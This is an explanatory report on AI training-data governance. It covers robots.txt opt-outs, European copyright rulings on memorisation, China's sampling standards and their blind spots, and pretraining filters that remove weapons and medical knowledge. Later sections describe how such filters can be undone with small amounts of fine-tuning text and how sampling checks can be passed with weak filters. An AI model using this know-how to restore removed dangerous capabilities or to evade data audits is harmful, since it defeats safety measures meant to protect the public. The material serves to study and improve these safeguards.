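The promises about crawling apply to crawlers that a signatory runs or has run on its behalf. They do not clearly cover datasets that another organisation has already collected, although many developers get their web text from such datasets. Rights holders also have few ways to check compliance. The advocate general points them to the public summary of training data, but they can seldom tell from it whether a particular page was used.

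### How robots.txt works

Robots.txt is a plain text file that a website's owner puts at a fixed address on the site. Crawlers are supposed to fetch it first, find the rules for their own name and obey them. Here is an example:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first group is a request for GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, to stay off the whole site. The second is a request for all other crawlers to avoid one folder.

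Website owners started using robots.txt files in the 1990s to manage search engines, and the format is poorly suited to copyright. It names crawlers, so an owner has to know each AI company's crawler and add new ones as they appear. It controls which pages a crawler may fetch but can't set conditions on how they are used, so a page collected by a permitted crawler can end up in a public dataset and then in many models. It also works by web address, so a novelist can't use it to protect a copy of her book on somebody else's site. Nor can anyone use it to recall pages already collected.

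The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has been working on the second of these problems. IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) proposes a new type of line in robots.txt for specifying how others may use a site's content. On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a simpler proposal, shown as the third group in the example. It uses the ordinary format, but the name stands for a purpose, AI training, so the group covers every participating company. In the example, it opts the site out of training except for the press kit.

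AI developers differ in when, or whether, they will support the training opt-out token. OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) gives early 2027 for Google and 1 February 2027 for Microsoft. Anthropic has begun introducing support, while Meta has made no commitment, according to *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

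The same line will also have different effects at Google and Microsoft. Google will treat it as a block on Google-Extended, its existing control, which covers both training and grounding in the Gemini app. A publisher that refuses training will therefore also disappear from some of Gemini's answers. Microsoft will offer separate settings for the two uses. Sasson notes that a file without the new group expresses no preference, even if it has a rule addressed to all crawlers. Owners will therefore get no protection from the new signal until they edit their files.

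Compliance is hard to judge from outside. Abu-Fadel cites figures from ScalePost, a company that tracked more than 50 publisher properties and found that crawlers from the four companies made about a billion requests in 30 days, only 0.15% of them for robots.txt. A low share can be consistent with compliance, because a crawler can read the file once and then fetch thousands of pages under its rules. The figure still works out at up to 1,000 checks per property per day. Compliance depends on whether the crawlers then fetched forbidden pages, which the percentage does not show.

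### Memorised works in European courts

Models can memorise some of the works they train on and reproduce them almost word for word. Two courts disagreed in November 2025 about what this means legally.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the model's parameters contained copies of the lyrics, even though no lyric is stored in any one place. It held that the text-and-data-mining exception did not cover these copies, because memorising a work goes beyond analysing it. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output.

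A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about an image generator. Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that any training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was itself an infringing copy, which Stability had imported. The judge rejected this argument because the model did not store Getty's photographs. She did find some trade mark infringement where the model had generated images with Getty's watermark. Getty then got permission to appeal the copyright ruling.

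The rulings differ partly because of the facts. The model in the Munich case reproduced lyrics nearly intact, while the one in the London case did not hold the pictures in any recognisable form. British copyright law also differs from the EU's. The Munich reasoning is more worrying for developers because it could make a model unlawful to distribute even if they obtained every training document properly. Removing duplicates from the corpus is a fairly cheap precaution. Models memorise text most readily when it occurs many times, as popular lyrics do, so removing the repeats lowers the legal risk as well as the computing bill.

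### The arguments over permission

Rights holders object first to not being paid. In its brief to Judge Stein, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that training does not serve a transformative purpose and that robust licensing markets for training data already exist. It argues that developers directly harm those markets when they take works without paying, and that knowingly using pirated copies should count heavily against them. Publishers also dislike having to opt out. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, objects that Kelley's proposal treats training as permitted by default. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive called it "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to avoid material from Common Crawl or other third parties. A right to refuse may also be of little use to a publisher that depends on the companies for its readers. *The first AI opinion and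 the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) criticises the advocate general for assuming that publishers can bargain, when no competition authority has found that they can.

Developers reply that copyright protects expression, and that a model learns facts and patterns from it. OpenAI and Microsoft make this argument in New York, and *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, also defends training as fair use. The US government has taken their side. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that the government told the court that a strong AI industry is a national interest, and that the dilution theory is "deeply flawed" because it counts competition from non-infringing works. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, adds that copyright still applies to what a model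 produces, so authors keep a remedy even if training is free. Biga prefers opt-outs because requiring a licence for every item would make many sources impractical to use, but wants clear, standard rules on when an opt-out is valid.

Much of the American dispute depends on a circular question. Authors lose licence fees from unpaid training only if they were entitled to charge for it, which is what the judge has to decide. The market dilution argument, that AI-generated books reduce sales of authors' own books, avoids this circularity because lost sales are a harm whether or not authors can charge for training. Authors would have to prove those losses, which the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* did not do.

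### What opt-outs do to the corpus

Opt-outs protect rights holders but make training data somewhat less diverse. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supply widely used training datasets. Between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt rules came to restrict more than 5% of all tokens in C4, a cleaned collection of web text, and more than 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Websites' terms of service restricted 45% of C4. These figures predate the shared signal and two more years of lawsuits, so they probably understate current restrictions.

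Opt-outs also remove some kinds of text more than others. News sites and forums were quick to add restrictions, but a company that wants customers to find its products has little reason to. A crawler that obeys every opt-out will therefore tend to collect more marketing and less journalism. The effect could be worse in a small language, where a handful of newspapers may supply most of the well-edited text.

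How much respecting opt-outs harms a model depends on the subject. Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained models with and without the sites that had opted out. They found almost no difference in general knowledge, presumably because other pages repeat the same facts. But removing the major publishers lowered performance in specialist fields such as biomedicine.

Developers can go further and use only public-domain and openly licensed text. Kandpal and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of it for *The Common Pile v0.1* and trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it. The models performed about as well as early Llama models of the same size, which Meta trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power. They did well on knowledge and programming but relatively badly on some tests of everyday common sense. The researchers suspected that this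 was because open licences are rare on the personal blogs and hobby sites where people write about ordinary life. Developers could try to license this writing, but they would have to negotiate with many individual authors, and each negotiation would cost more than the text is worth.

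## Checking a data source by sampling: the Chinese standards

A developer that has obtained its data lawfully must still check what is in it. Nobody can read a whole corpus, so Chinese standards rely heavily on acceptance sampling, which factories use to check deliveries. An inspector draws a random sample from a batch, counts the faulty items and rejects the whole batch if the sample contains too many. China has the most detailed procedures of this kind for training data. They work well for common faults but reveal almost nothing about rare, dangerous documents.

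### Binding rules, standards and guidance

The binding rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 7 requires providers to use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and get people's consent before using their personal information, unless the law allows otherwise. Providers must also take effective measures to increase the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of the data. Article 4 lists banned content and requires providers to take measures against discrimination when selecting training data, but neither article sets a numerical threshold.

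The Measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public there is exempt.

The numbers come from two national standards, in effect since 1 November 2025. GB/T 45654-2025 covers generative AI services as a whole. An English translation is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). GB/T 45652-2025 deals more closely with pretraining and fine-tuning data, and its Chinese text is 国家市场监督管理总局、国家标准化管理委员会's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025). The T in both names means the standards are recommended, not compulsory.

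China also has general guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, and the national computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that one of its countermeasures is to exclude sensitive training data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The framework's stated reason, quoted in China Daily, is that extremists or terrorists could otherwise learn to design, make and use such weapons. The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into standards quickly.

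TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The data risks in the framework include false or biased content, unclear sources, poor synthetic data and poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data.

### From source to corpus

In GB/T 45654, a source can be a website's domain name, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. A developer that follows the standard would:

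1. Sample the source before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful ("illegal and unhealthy" in the translation), the developer must not collect from that source. The sampling can use human reviewers, keywords or classifiers.
2. Keep provenance records. Open datasets need a licence or other authorisation, and a developer's own crawls need collection records. Purchased data needs a contract, along with the seller's commitments and evidence about its source, quality and safety. Users' conversations need a record of their permission. The developer must also leave out anything whose owner has forbidden collection, for example through robots.txt.
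3. Sample the data again after collection. If more than 5% is unacceptable, the developer must not train on data from that source. The second check can catch a site that has changed, or a crawl that reached parts of it the first sample missed.
4. Use several sources for each language and each type of data, and combine foreign data with domestic data in a reasonable proportion, which the standard does not define.
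5. Filter all the data before training.
6. Spot-check the result. For each type of data, such as text or images, people check at least 4,000 random items and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, with a pass rate of 98%.

GB/T 45652 has the same 5% limit and pass rates, but stricter provenance rules. Every item from a website must carry its web address, and an assessor checks at least 1,000 items from each kind of source for this information. Each source must also supply at least 1% of its type of data. If every domain counted as a separate source, a developer could use at most 100 websites per language, so the rule makes sense only if a source can be much larger than a website.

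An appendix to GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
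| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invading privacy, endangering health |
| Content unfit for specially sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance |

The 5% limit on sources covers the 29 risks in the first four groups, none of which mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An article promoting terrorism would count towards the limit, but a technical paper on growing a dangerous virus probably would not, unless an official decided that it endangered national security.

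Developers who follow the appendix also build a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least once a week. It must have at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so developers can choose how to distribute the other 7,500. The library does not have to cover privacy or copyright, which is sensible, because a keyword can't show whether somebody gave permission.

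### How much a sample can show

Suppose that 5% of a corpus is unacceptable. A random sample of 4,000 items will contain about 200 unacceptable ones, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 4,000) ≈ 0.0068

or about 0.7 percentage points. About 95% of such samples would therefore give an estimate between 4.3% and 5.7%. The size of the corpus hardly matters. A sample of 4,000 measures ten billion documents about as precisely as one million, which is why sampling is so cheap.

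The 96% pass rate allows up to 160 unacceptable items in a sample of 4,000. A corpus's chance of passing falls steeply around that point:

| True share of unacceptable items | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3% | over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 4% | 52% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.2% |

The test is precise as long as the reviewers judge correctly. If they miss one in five unacceptable items, a corpus in which 5% of items are unacceptable will appear to have 4% and pass about half the time.

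However, a developer can pass the test with a filter that misses most of the unacceptable items. If a source just meets the 5% limit, removing about a fifth of those items brings the rate down to 4%. Removing a little under a third brings it to 3.5%, where the corpus is very likely to pass.

The software check covers so many items that random error is negligible, but it finds only the faults the software recognises. If a developer used the same classifier to filter the data and then to check it, the check would find almost nothing wrong, however much the classifier had missed.

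The checks on individual sources could be much weaker, because the standard doesn't say how many items to sample. If a developer samples 20 documents from a source and one is unacceptable, the rate is exactly 5% and the source passes. A source with a true rate of 10%, twice the limit, would have a 39% chance of passing. With a sample of 1,000, the same source would almost never pass. But drawing 1,000 documents twice from each of a million domains would require two billion checks, which only software could do.

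Alternatively, the standard allows a developer to treat a large open dataset as one source, but an acceptable overall rate can then mask bad websites. If a dataset consists of 100 websites of equal size and four contain only unacceptable material, the overall rate is 4%, which is within the limit, even though each of those four sites would fail if the developer checked it separately.

Rejecting whole sources also wastes good data. If a source is dropped because 6% of its documents are unacceptable, the developer loses 94 acceptable documents for every six bad ones. The loss would matter most in a language with few sources.

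### Why sampling misses rare dangers

Now suppose that one document in 100,000 contains dangerous information about weapons. The chance that a sample of 4,000 contains none of them is

(1 − 0.00001)^4,000 ≈ 0.96

so the check would miss the problem completely 96% of the time. At this rate, a corpus as large as the 7.75 billion web documents that the K2 Team scored would contain 77,500 dangerous ones.

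Finding nothing in a sample is therefore weak evidence that the source contains no dangerous content. Under the statistical "rule of three", if a random sample of n items contains no faults, the true fault rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a sample of 4,000 items, that limit is one in 1,333, so a corpus of 7.75 billion documents could still contain about 5.8 million dangerous ones.

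A larger sample would be of limited help. If a type of document occurs once in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 documents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At a minute each, this would take one person about two and a half working years. The developer would then know that such documents exist, but not where the others are. It could also still keep the source, because three documents in 300,000 are far below the 5% limit.

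A stricter limit would not solve this. GB/T 45654 already has a zero-tolerance test for personal information: in a sample of 4,000 items, every item that contains such information must have the person's consent or another legal basis. If one item in 1,000 lacked a legal basis, the corpus would have only a 2% chance of passing. But if only one in 100,000 did, the chance would be 96% again, because the sample would usually contain no such items.

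Percentage limits suit faults whose harm depends on how common they are, such as abusive language, but not weapons information, where a few detailed documents might be enough to cause harm. To exclude this material, as Framework 2.0 recommends, a developer needs a filter that scans every document. Such a filter would not fully address the framework's concern, because the framework also warns about AI systems that retrieve information while answering, as Sheehan and Singer note.

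### How binding is a recommended standard?

A company can legally ignore a recommended standard, but this could be risky if it has to register its service. Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. GB/T 45654 is mainly for these services and, according to its introduction, supports filing and registration. Officials can therefore use it as a checklist, and a company that departed from it would probably have to justify its own methods.

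Good records would also help a company after registration, because inspectors can require a provider to explain where its training data came from and how it labelled the data. If a provider breaks the Measures and no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue warnings or order corrections. In serious cases, or if the provider refuses to make the corrections, they can suspend the service.

It is unclear how strictly officials apply the standard. CSET doubts whether they can enforce its stricter parts, given "cutthroat competition" and how quickly Chinese companies release models. The sample sizes and pass rates in GB/T 45654 are in an appendix marked "for reference", although GB/T 45652 has them in its main text. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the many organisations that drafted GB/T 45654, so large companies presumably thought they could meet its requirements.

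Testing for poisoned data is less developed, and GB/T 45652 makes it optional. In September 2026 Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of China's internet regulator, said regular professional testing for contaminated training data was still lacking and urgently needed, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

In other respects, officials may demand more than the standard does. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2024 report that the regulator required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers were safe. The standard published a year later requires only 2,000. According to the same report, models also had to refuse to answer a separate set of 5,000 to 10,000 questions, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

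### Political content

The standards' definition of safety includes political censorship. CSET (2025) interprets the standards as reflecting the leadership's concern that AI might produce content "the Communist Party finds objectionable". An introductory note in *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET's translation of the draft of GB/T 45652, adds that safety in the draft includes censoring criticism of Party rule and content that shows China in an unflattering light. Sheehan and Singer consider control of politically sensitive content the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far.

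The keyword minimums are consistent with this. The minimum for each risk in the group that contains subversion and separatism is twice the minimum for each kind of discrimination. But that group also includes terrorism, violence and pornography, which many governments restrict.

The stated aims of the Interim Measures are the healthy development of generative AI, national security, the public interest and the protection of citizens' rights. GB/T 45652 argues in its introduction that training data directly determines the quality and safety of what a model produces. That technical claim is largely right, and developers elsewhere filter their data for the same reason, but there is dispute over what counts as unsafe.

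### Do safety filters help censors?

Ball and Hackemann argue that researchers who develop methods for making AI safe are unintentionally building tools for censorship, because these methods work for any purpose. A keyword list or classifier can remove instructions for making a bomb or accounts of a massacre, depending on who chooses the targets. As evidence that censors already use such methods, they cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies filter out "problematic" information and compile sensitive keywords.

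An operator can change a chatbot's hidden instructions almost instantly and at negligible cost, but the effect is superficial. Few organisations can filter pretraining data, because it requires great technical skill, a very large amount of computing and control of the whole training process. Filtering has much deeper effects, however, because a model cannot produce information that was absent from its training unless somebody supplies it later.

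Such a gap in a model's knowledge can hinder a terrorist, but it can also keep a student from learning about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. People with uncensored internet access could supply the missing facts in a prompt, but those in a censored country, who need the model most, often could not.

Censorship can also spread through public data. Ball and Hackemann cite studies showing that Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has heavily influenced the text available for training. A developer outside China can therefore end up with politically filtered data even if it applies no such filter itself.

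Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, because they think models without safeguards would make it much easier for criminals and terrorists to harm people. They recommend giving independent auditors access to companies' methods and data, developing better tests for suppressed information, and preserving competition between models so users have alternatives.

Safety researchers would probably reply that their work does little to help censors. Governments had keyword lists long before language models, and can ban a foreign model, an objection that Ball and Hackemann discuss. Researchers could also point out that a weapons filter can have a narrow, documented purpose without removing material on history or politics.

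This reply is convincing for simple keyword filters but less so for advanced classifiers. Ball and Hackemann note that better language models make it easier to remove abstract ideas and viewpoints, as well as particular facts. Deleting every page that mentions 1989 would leave an obvious gap, but a more precise filter could remove only the critical accounts and keep the official version, so users would be less likely to notice the omission.

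Much therefore depends on who chooses the targets and whether outsiders can check the results. China publishes its risk categories, but the standard does not require companies to publish their keywords. Developers of weapons filters also have a reason to keep their keywords secret, because a detailed list of dangerous terms could help someone looking for the information. An auditor could instead check a random sample of the documents a filter removed. If a developer were using a weapons filter for censorship, political material would be common among those documents, so sampling would work well. Even if political material made up only 1% of them, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 40 examples.

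## Building a filter and choosing its threshold

A filter that scores every document can find the rare dangerous ones that sampling misses. But if it wrongly flags one harmless document in a hundred, it will remove millions of them from a large corpus. How much useful text the developer loses depends on the threshold and the order of the checks.

### The procedure

1. Write down what to remove and what to keep. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, set out to remove medicine from a corpus while keeping biology. Their definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments and virology, but not epidemiology, psychology or childcare. They based it mostly on the subjects in the medical exams they later used to test their models.
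2. Collect labelled examples of both kinds. Near misses are the most useful harmless examples. If the only harmless text in a weapons classifier's training set is news and recipes, the classifier may learn to flag all biology.
3. Screen cheaply, starting with web addresses, because software can reject a whole site without analysing its pages. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pipeline for cleaning web text, drops adult sites this way. A keyword search can then pick out the documents that need a closer look.
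4. Score those documents with a classifier.
5. Set the threshold, ideally by training small models on data filtered at several thresholds and comparing the results.
6. Replace the removed text. Otherwise the filtered model trains on less data, and the developer can't tell whether the filter or the shortage caused a weaker result. The replacement matters too. O'Brien and colleagues used documents that contained suspicious keywords but that their classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.
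7. Read samples by hand from both sides of the threshold. The removed documents show how precise the filter is, and the likeliest misses are among those that scored just below the threshold.

Filtering seems to limit broad domains of knowledge more effectively than narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). One likely reason is that a subject has its own vocabulary, whereas a behaviour such as flattery can appear in text about anything.

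Some developers skip the classifier and remove everything the keywords match. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes such a filter, which researchers built to study how text about AI affects a model's behaviour. They wanted to miss as little as possible, and their keyword rules flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. They considered the method acceptable for an experiment but probably unsuitable for a commercial model.

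Filters with similar aims can also remove very different amounts of text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and then ran seven filters on the same samples of Common Crawl. A word list used in cleaning the C4 corpus removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of sentences that named identifiable people, depending on the group of people, while Perspective, a widely used classifier for abusive language, removed about 0.1%. Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that most developers now keep their filtering scripts private, so outsiders can rarely compare the filters behind commercial models in this way.

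### The arithmetic of rare documents

Suppose that a corpus has 1 billion documents and that 1 in 10,000 is harmful, which makes 100,000. A classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents. It removes 95,000 harmful documents and about 10 million harmless ones, so its precision is

95,000 / (95,000 + 9,999,000) ≈ 0.9%

About 99 of every 100 documents the filter removes are harmless, even though it classifies 99% of the corpus correctly. Accuracy is a misleading measure for rare content, because a program that removed nothing would be right 99.99% of the time. For half of the removed documents to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500, roughly the share of documents that are harmful.

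A keyword screen can help. O'Brien and colleagues built one that flagged 8.4% of pretraining documents and caught 98% of its target documents in a labelled test set. The second column of figures below applies those rates to the example, and the last column changes one assumption.

| | Classifier alone | Keyword screen first | Keyword screen first, with harder documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents the classifier scores | 1 billion | 84 million | 84 million |
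| Harmful documents removed | 95,000 | 93,100 | 93,100 |
| Harmless documents removed | 10 million | 839,000 | 9 million |
| Precision | 0.9% | 10% | 1% |
| Recall | 95% | 93% | 93% |

The screen would raise precision to about 10%, with slightly lower recall, if the classifier's false-alarm rate stayed at 1% on the documents that contain the keywords. That is unlikely, because the screen mostly clears documents such as recipes and football reports, which the classifier would seldom have flagged anyway. The remaining documents include vaccine research and textbook chapters, which share much of their vocabulary with the dangerous documents and are the hardest to judge.

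The last column assumes that 90% of the original false alarms contained the keywords. The classifier then wrongly flags almost 11% of the harmless documents it scores, and precision hardly improves. The real figures probably fall between the two columns. Even in the worse case, the screen saves compute because the classifier scores only a twelfth of the corpus. The developer could use the saved compute for a better classifier.

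Low precision does little damage to the corpus as a whole, since 10 million documents are only 1% of it, but the loss is serious because it falls mainly on a few subjects. If the corpus had 20 million documents on biology, chemistry and medicine, and nearly all the false alarms were among them, the filter would remove almost half of them.

### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six methods of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They were working at Anthropic, and filtered the pretraining data for models that they trained from scratch. Their methods fall into five families:

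| Family | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learns from labelled examples | Moderate |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, compares each document with written rules | High |
| Holdout loss | Software checks whether a model specialised in CBRN text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | High |
| FastText | A very simple classifier scores words and pairs of words | Low |
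| Name matching | Software measures how densely a document mentions listed harmful items | Lowest |

The researchers had no labelled documents, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A version of the model without refusal training wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons.

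They compared most of the methods by F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect filter has an F1 of 1. The score is low if either precision or recall is low, so a filter can't do well by removing everything. The prompted classifier scored highest at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94.

Such scores are a poor guide to precision on a real corpus, because F1 depends on how common harmful documents are. The classifier in the worked example would have an F1 of 0.97 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, but only 0.02 on the billion-document corpus.

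Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used the fine-tuned classifier. They also tried combining it with either name matching or the prompted classifier as a second step. Name matching did not consistently help. Adding the prompted classifier, which had performed best on the generated documents, made the result worse, and models trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

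The researchers suspected that the generated documents were too unlike real web pages to be a good test. They also thought "harmful" might be too subtle to define in a prompt, while a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples. The increase was small and may have been partly chance, but the second step clearly did not help. Despite the expense, a developer should therefore choose between filters by training models on the filtered data rather than relying on classifier scores alone.

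They chose the fine-tuned classifier on its own, with a threshold of 0.939. At this setting, the accuracy of a medium-sized model on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of only 2.9 percentage points. Chen and colleagues call it a 33% reduction because each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would get 25% right by guessing. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that level and the filtered one 5.8 points above it:

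1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

If a model answers correctly whenever it knows the answer and otherwise guesses, a score of 33.7% means it knows about 12% of the answers, and 30.8% means about 8%. Subtracting the guesses is reasonable, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points for each score. If that is a standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 22% to 44%.

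The filter caused no significant drop in performance on general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology. The results for mathematics were too noisy to interpret. The researchers drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both datasets had the same number of examples. They also read samples of the flagged text and found that it matched what they wanted to remove. This suggests the filter was precise but doesn't show how much it missed.

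The experiment shows that filtering can reduce a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject with little harm to its other abilities, but the unfiltered model knew few of the answers. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge. Anthropic has since become less optimistic about filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105 for their main classifier, but other developers can't use this number as a guide because each classifier has its own scale. Comparing what filters achieve is also difficult. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that companies' model documentation often omits how much data they filtered and how much computing this took.

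### Removing documents or tokens

All these filters keep or remove whole documents, but many documents cover more than one subject. A news report about a war may include a paragraph on a disease outbreak. Rathi and Radford found that 18% of the documents in their corpus of educational web pages counted as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Many other documents contained a few medical tokens that a document filter would leave in. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages.

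Rathi and Radford therefore compared document filtering with two ways of filtering individual tokens. Take the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch", where "inserted the catheter" is medical:

- With loss masking, the model still receives the whole sentence, but the training program does not adjust its parameters to predict the medical words. The context stays coherent, though the model may learn something from the words it receives.
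- With replacement, the program also swaps the medical words for a placeholder. The model never receives them, but the sentence has a hole in it.

Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word such as "virus" can be medical in one place and refer to a computer program in another. To create the training labels, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into features people can describe. They found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs, to capture whole phrases.

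This was too slow for the full corpus, so they used the labels to train a classifier that needs much less compute. It has 224 million parameters and uses the words on both sides of each token. On web pages it reached an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for an off-the-shelf model with 395 million parameters.

The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one experiment, the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, depending on the threshold. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

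The difference grew with model size. Rathi and Radford measured it as a compute slowdown, which is the computing used to train a filtered model divided by the computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 7,000 times with token replacement and about 30 times with document filtering.

The document-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered one with 330 million, and the token-filtered model was about as good as an unfiltered one with only about 22 million. These conversions assume that training tokens grow in proportion to parameters. The smallest model in the comparison had 61 million parameters, well above 22 million, so the 7,000 probably depends on extending a trend line and is best taken as a rough estimate.

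The filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams. The token-filtered models' written answers to health questions were rarely correct and much less coherent than those of unfiltered models. Some kept repeating the same phrase, and one blamed botulism, a form of food poisoning, on bullying, peer pressure and social media. A developer who removes a subject from the training data should expect a model to give false or garbled answers about it unless later training teaches the model to decline.

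Restoring the filtered knowledge can take far less work than the 7,000-fold slowdown suggests. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the comparison with models of up to about a billion parameters and measured how much medical text it took to undo each filter. The largest document-filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. The token-filtered model needed about 230,000, which is less text than two ordinary books. Token filtering was about twice as resistant, but neither filter would have delayed an attacker for long.

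Glarou and Jaggi's results also cast some doubt on whether token filtering is more selective. In their largest models, token filtering did more damage than document filtering on both medical and biology questions, and with either filter the damage to medicine was about three times the damage to biology. However, they tested only one setting of each filter at that size, whereas Rathi and Radford compared many.

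Glarou and Jaggi had more success when they used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, adjusting its parameters once every 50 training steps. Undoing this took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as undoing document filtering alone.

### Noisy labels and timing

Rathi and Radford tested how much a classifier's errors matter by flipping some of its labels at random. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold, but this removed more harmless text. Given enough training, large models could still learn the other subjects from the remaining text, though performance fell somewhat in every subject.

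The filter was only slightly worse when the classifier was trained on crude labels, with every token given the label of its document or sentence. This is useful for weapons text, because experts can label a thousand documents far more easily than a million tokens. In a related test, a token classifier trained on a weaker classifier's labels became more accurate than that weaker classifier, while a document classifier did not.

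Filtering works best when it begins at the start of training. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, its effect was about ten times weaker. A developer cannot make up for an unfiltered corpus by cleaning only the data for the later stages.

### Refusing questions about a missing subject

One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know about a dangerous subject to recognise questions about it and refuse them. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. Models trained with token replacement refused health questions about twice as often as unfiltered models did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. Loss masking gave slightly fewer refusals than no filtering. Models trained with document filtering did worst, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

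Rathi and Radford suggest that token-filtered models learn the easy task of distinguishing familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would also explain why the models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both subjects had been filtered out. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse a whole filtered subject, but would have trouble getting it to refuse only part of one.

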